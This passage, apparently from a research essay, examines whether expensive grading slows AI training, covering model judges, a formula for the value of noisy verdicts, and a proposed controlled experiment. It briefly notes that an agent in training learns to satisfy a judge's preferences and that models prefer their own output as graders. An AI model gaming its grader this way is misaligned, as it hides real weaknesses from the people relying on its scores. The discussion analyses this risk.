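Skills that are now expensive to grade would also not have to fall behind if better models made trusted grades cheap. This has already happened for much computer use and many written answers, which a small judge model can grade for a fraction of a cent each. It works when recognising good work is easier than producing it, or when an expert can write the necessary knowledge into a rubric.

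*TASTE* and METR's philosophical arguments directly test how well models recognize good work, and models do worse than people on both. Epoch found in November that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in a grader.

A weak judge could still be useful if its errors were random. In a choice between two proposals, a judge that is right 60% of the time supplies about a tenth as much information as one that is right 77% of the time, since the useful signal from a single verdict depends on

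(2p − 1)² ÷ (1 − (2p − 1)²)

where p is the judge's accuracy. This is 0.042 at 60% and 0.41 at 77%. Ten independent verdicts from the model would therefore replace one from a person, and at 8 cents each they would cost 80 cents. The catch is independence. Ten verdicts from the same model will mostly repeat its preferences, and an agent in training will learn to satisfy them. At 50% accuracy, the signal is zero and no number of verdicts would help.

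Grading by models might therefore change quickly once a model can judge a skill reliably. Until then, a lab that wants to train research judgement has to pay people to grade it, wait for real results, or hope that training on other skills transfers.

### Where grading recently became cheap

Skills whose grading cost fell sharply provide natural experiments. If cost was the obstacle, progress should speed up soon afterwards.

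Software repair fits this pattern. Slow tests held DeepSeek back in early 2025, but they no longer hold developers back. METR's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches 27 hours on the new tasks. But over the same period base models improved, labs bought many more tasks, and spending on computation grew, so the timing can't show which of these changes caused the increase.

Research reports allow a tighter comparison. Shao and colleagues used rubrics and a model judge to improve *DR Tulu* by almost 12 points from a fixed starting point. The cheap grader clearly led to better scores here, but model judges also graded the final test, so some of the gain may reflect how such judges grade.

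Formal mathematics and game rebuilding fit this pattern less well than they first seem to. Lean could check proofs for years before AI produced major new ones, and comparing a rebuilt game with the original was just as easy when volunteers did the rebuilding. In both cases cheap grading was already available, but progress became rapid only once models were capable enough to earn some rewards.

### What a clean test would hold constant

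An experimenter could avoid most of these problems by making grading artificially expensive. Suppose a lab picks 20 skills that programs can already grade reliably, such as writing database queries or repairing different kinds of software. The lab matches the skills by how long they take humans and how often the model succeeds at them before training. It then chooses ten at random and pretends each grade for those skills costs $100.

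The lab trains one copy of the model with a fixed grading budget and these invented prices. The lab may use judges, audits or transfer from the other ten skills to get around the high price. It trains a second copy with the same computation and tasks, but with every grade at its real, low price. The lab then uses the real tests to grade both copies on new tasks. The difference between the copies on the ten "expensive" skills measures the effect of grading cost, because difficulty, commercial value, clarity of instructions and quality of measurement are the same for both. At $7.50 per attempt, two runs of 51,200 attempts would cost about $770,000, which a large lab could easily afford.

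Wang, Lu and colleagues tested a small version of this by hiding some of the answers to mathematics questions, and a fifth of the answers was enough to keep most of the improvement. But the questions all came from similar mathematics, and voting among the model's own answers could fill in for the missing ones. Transfer would help less across 20 skills that varied more, and voting would not help with work such as legal memos.
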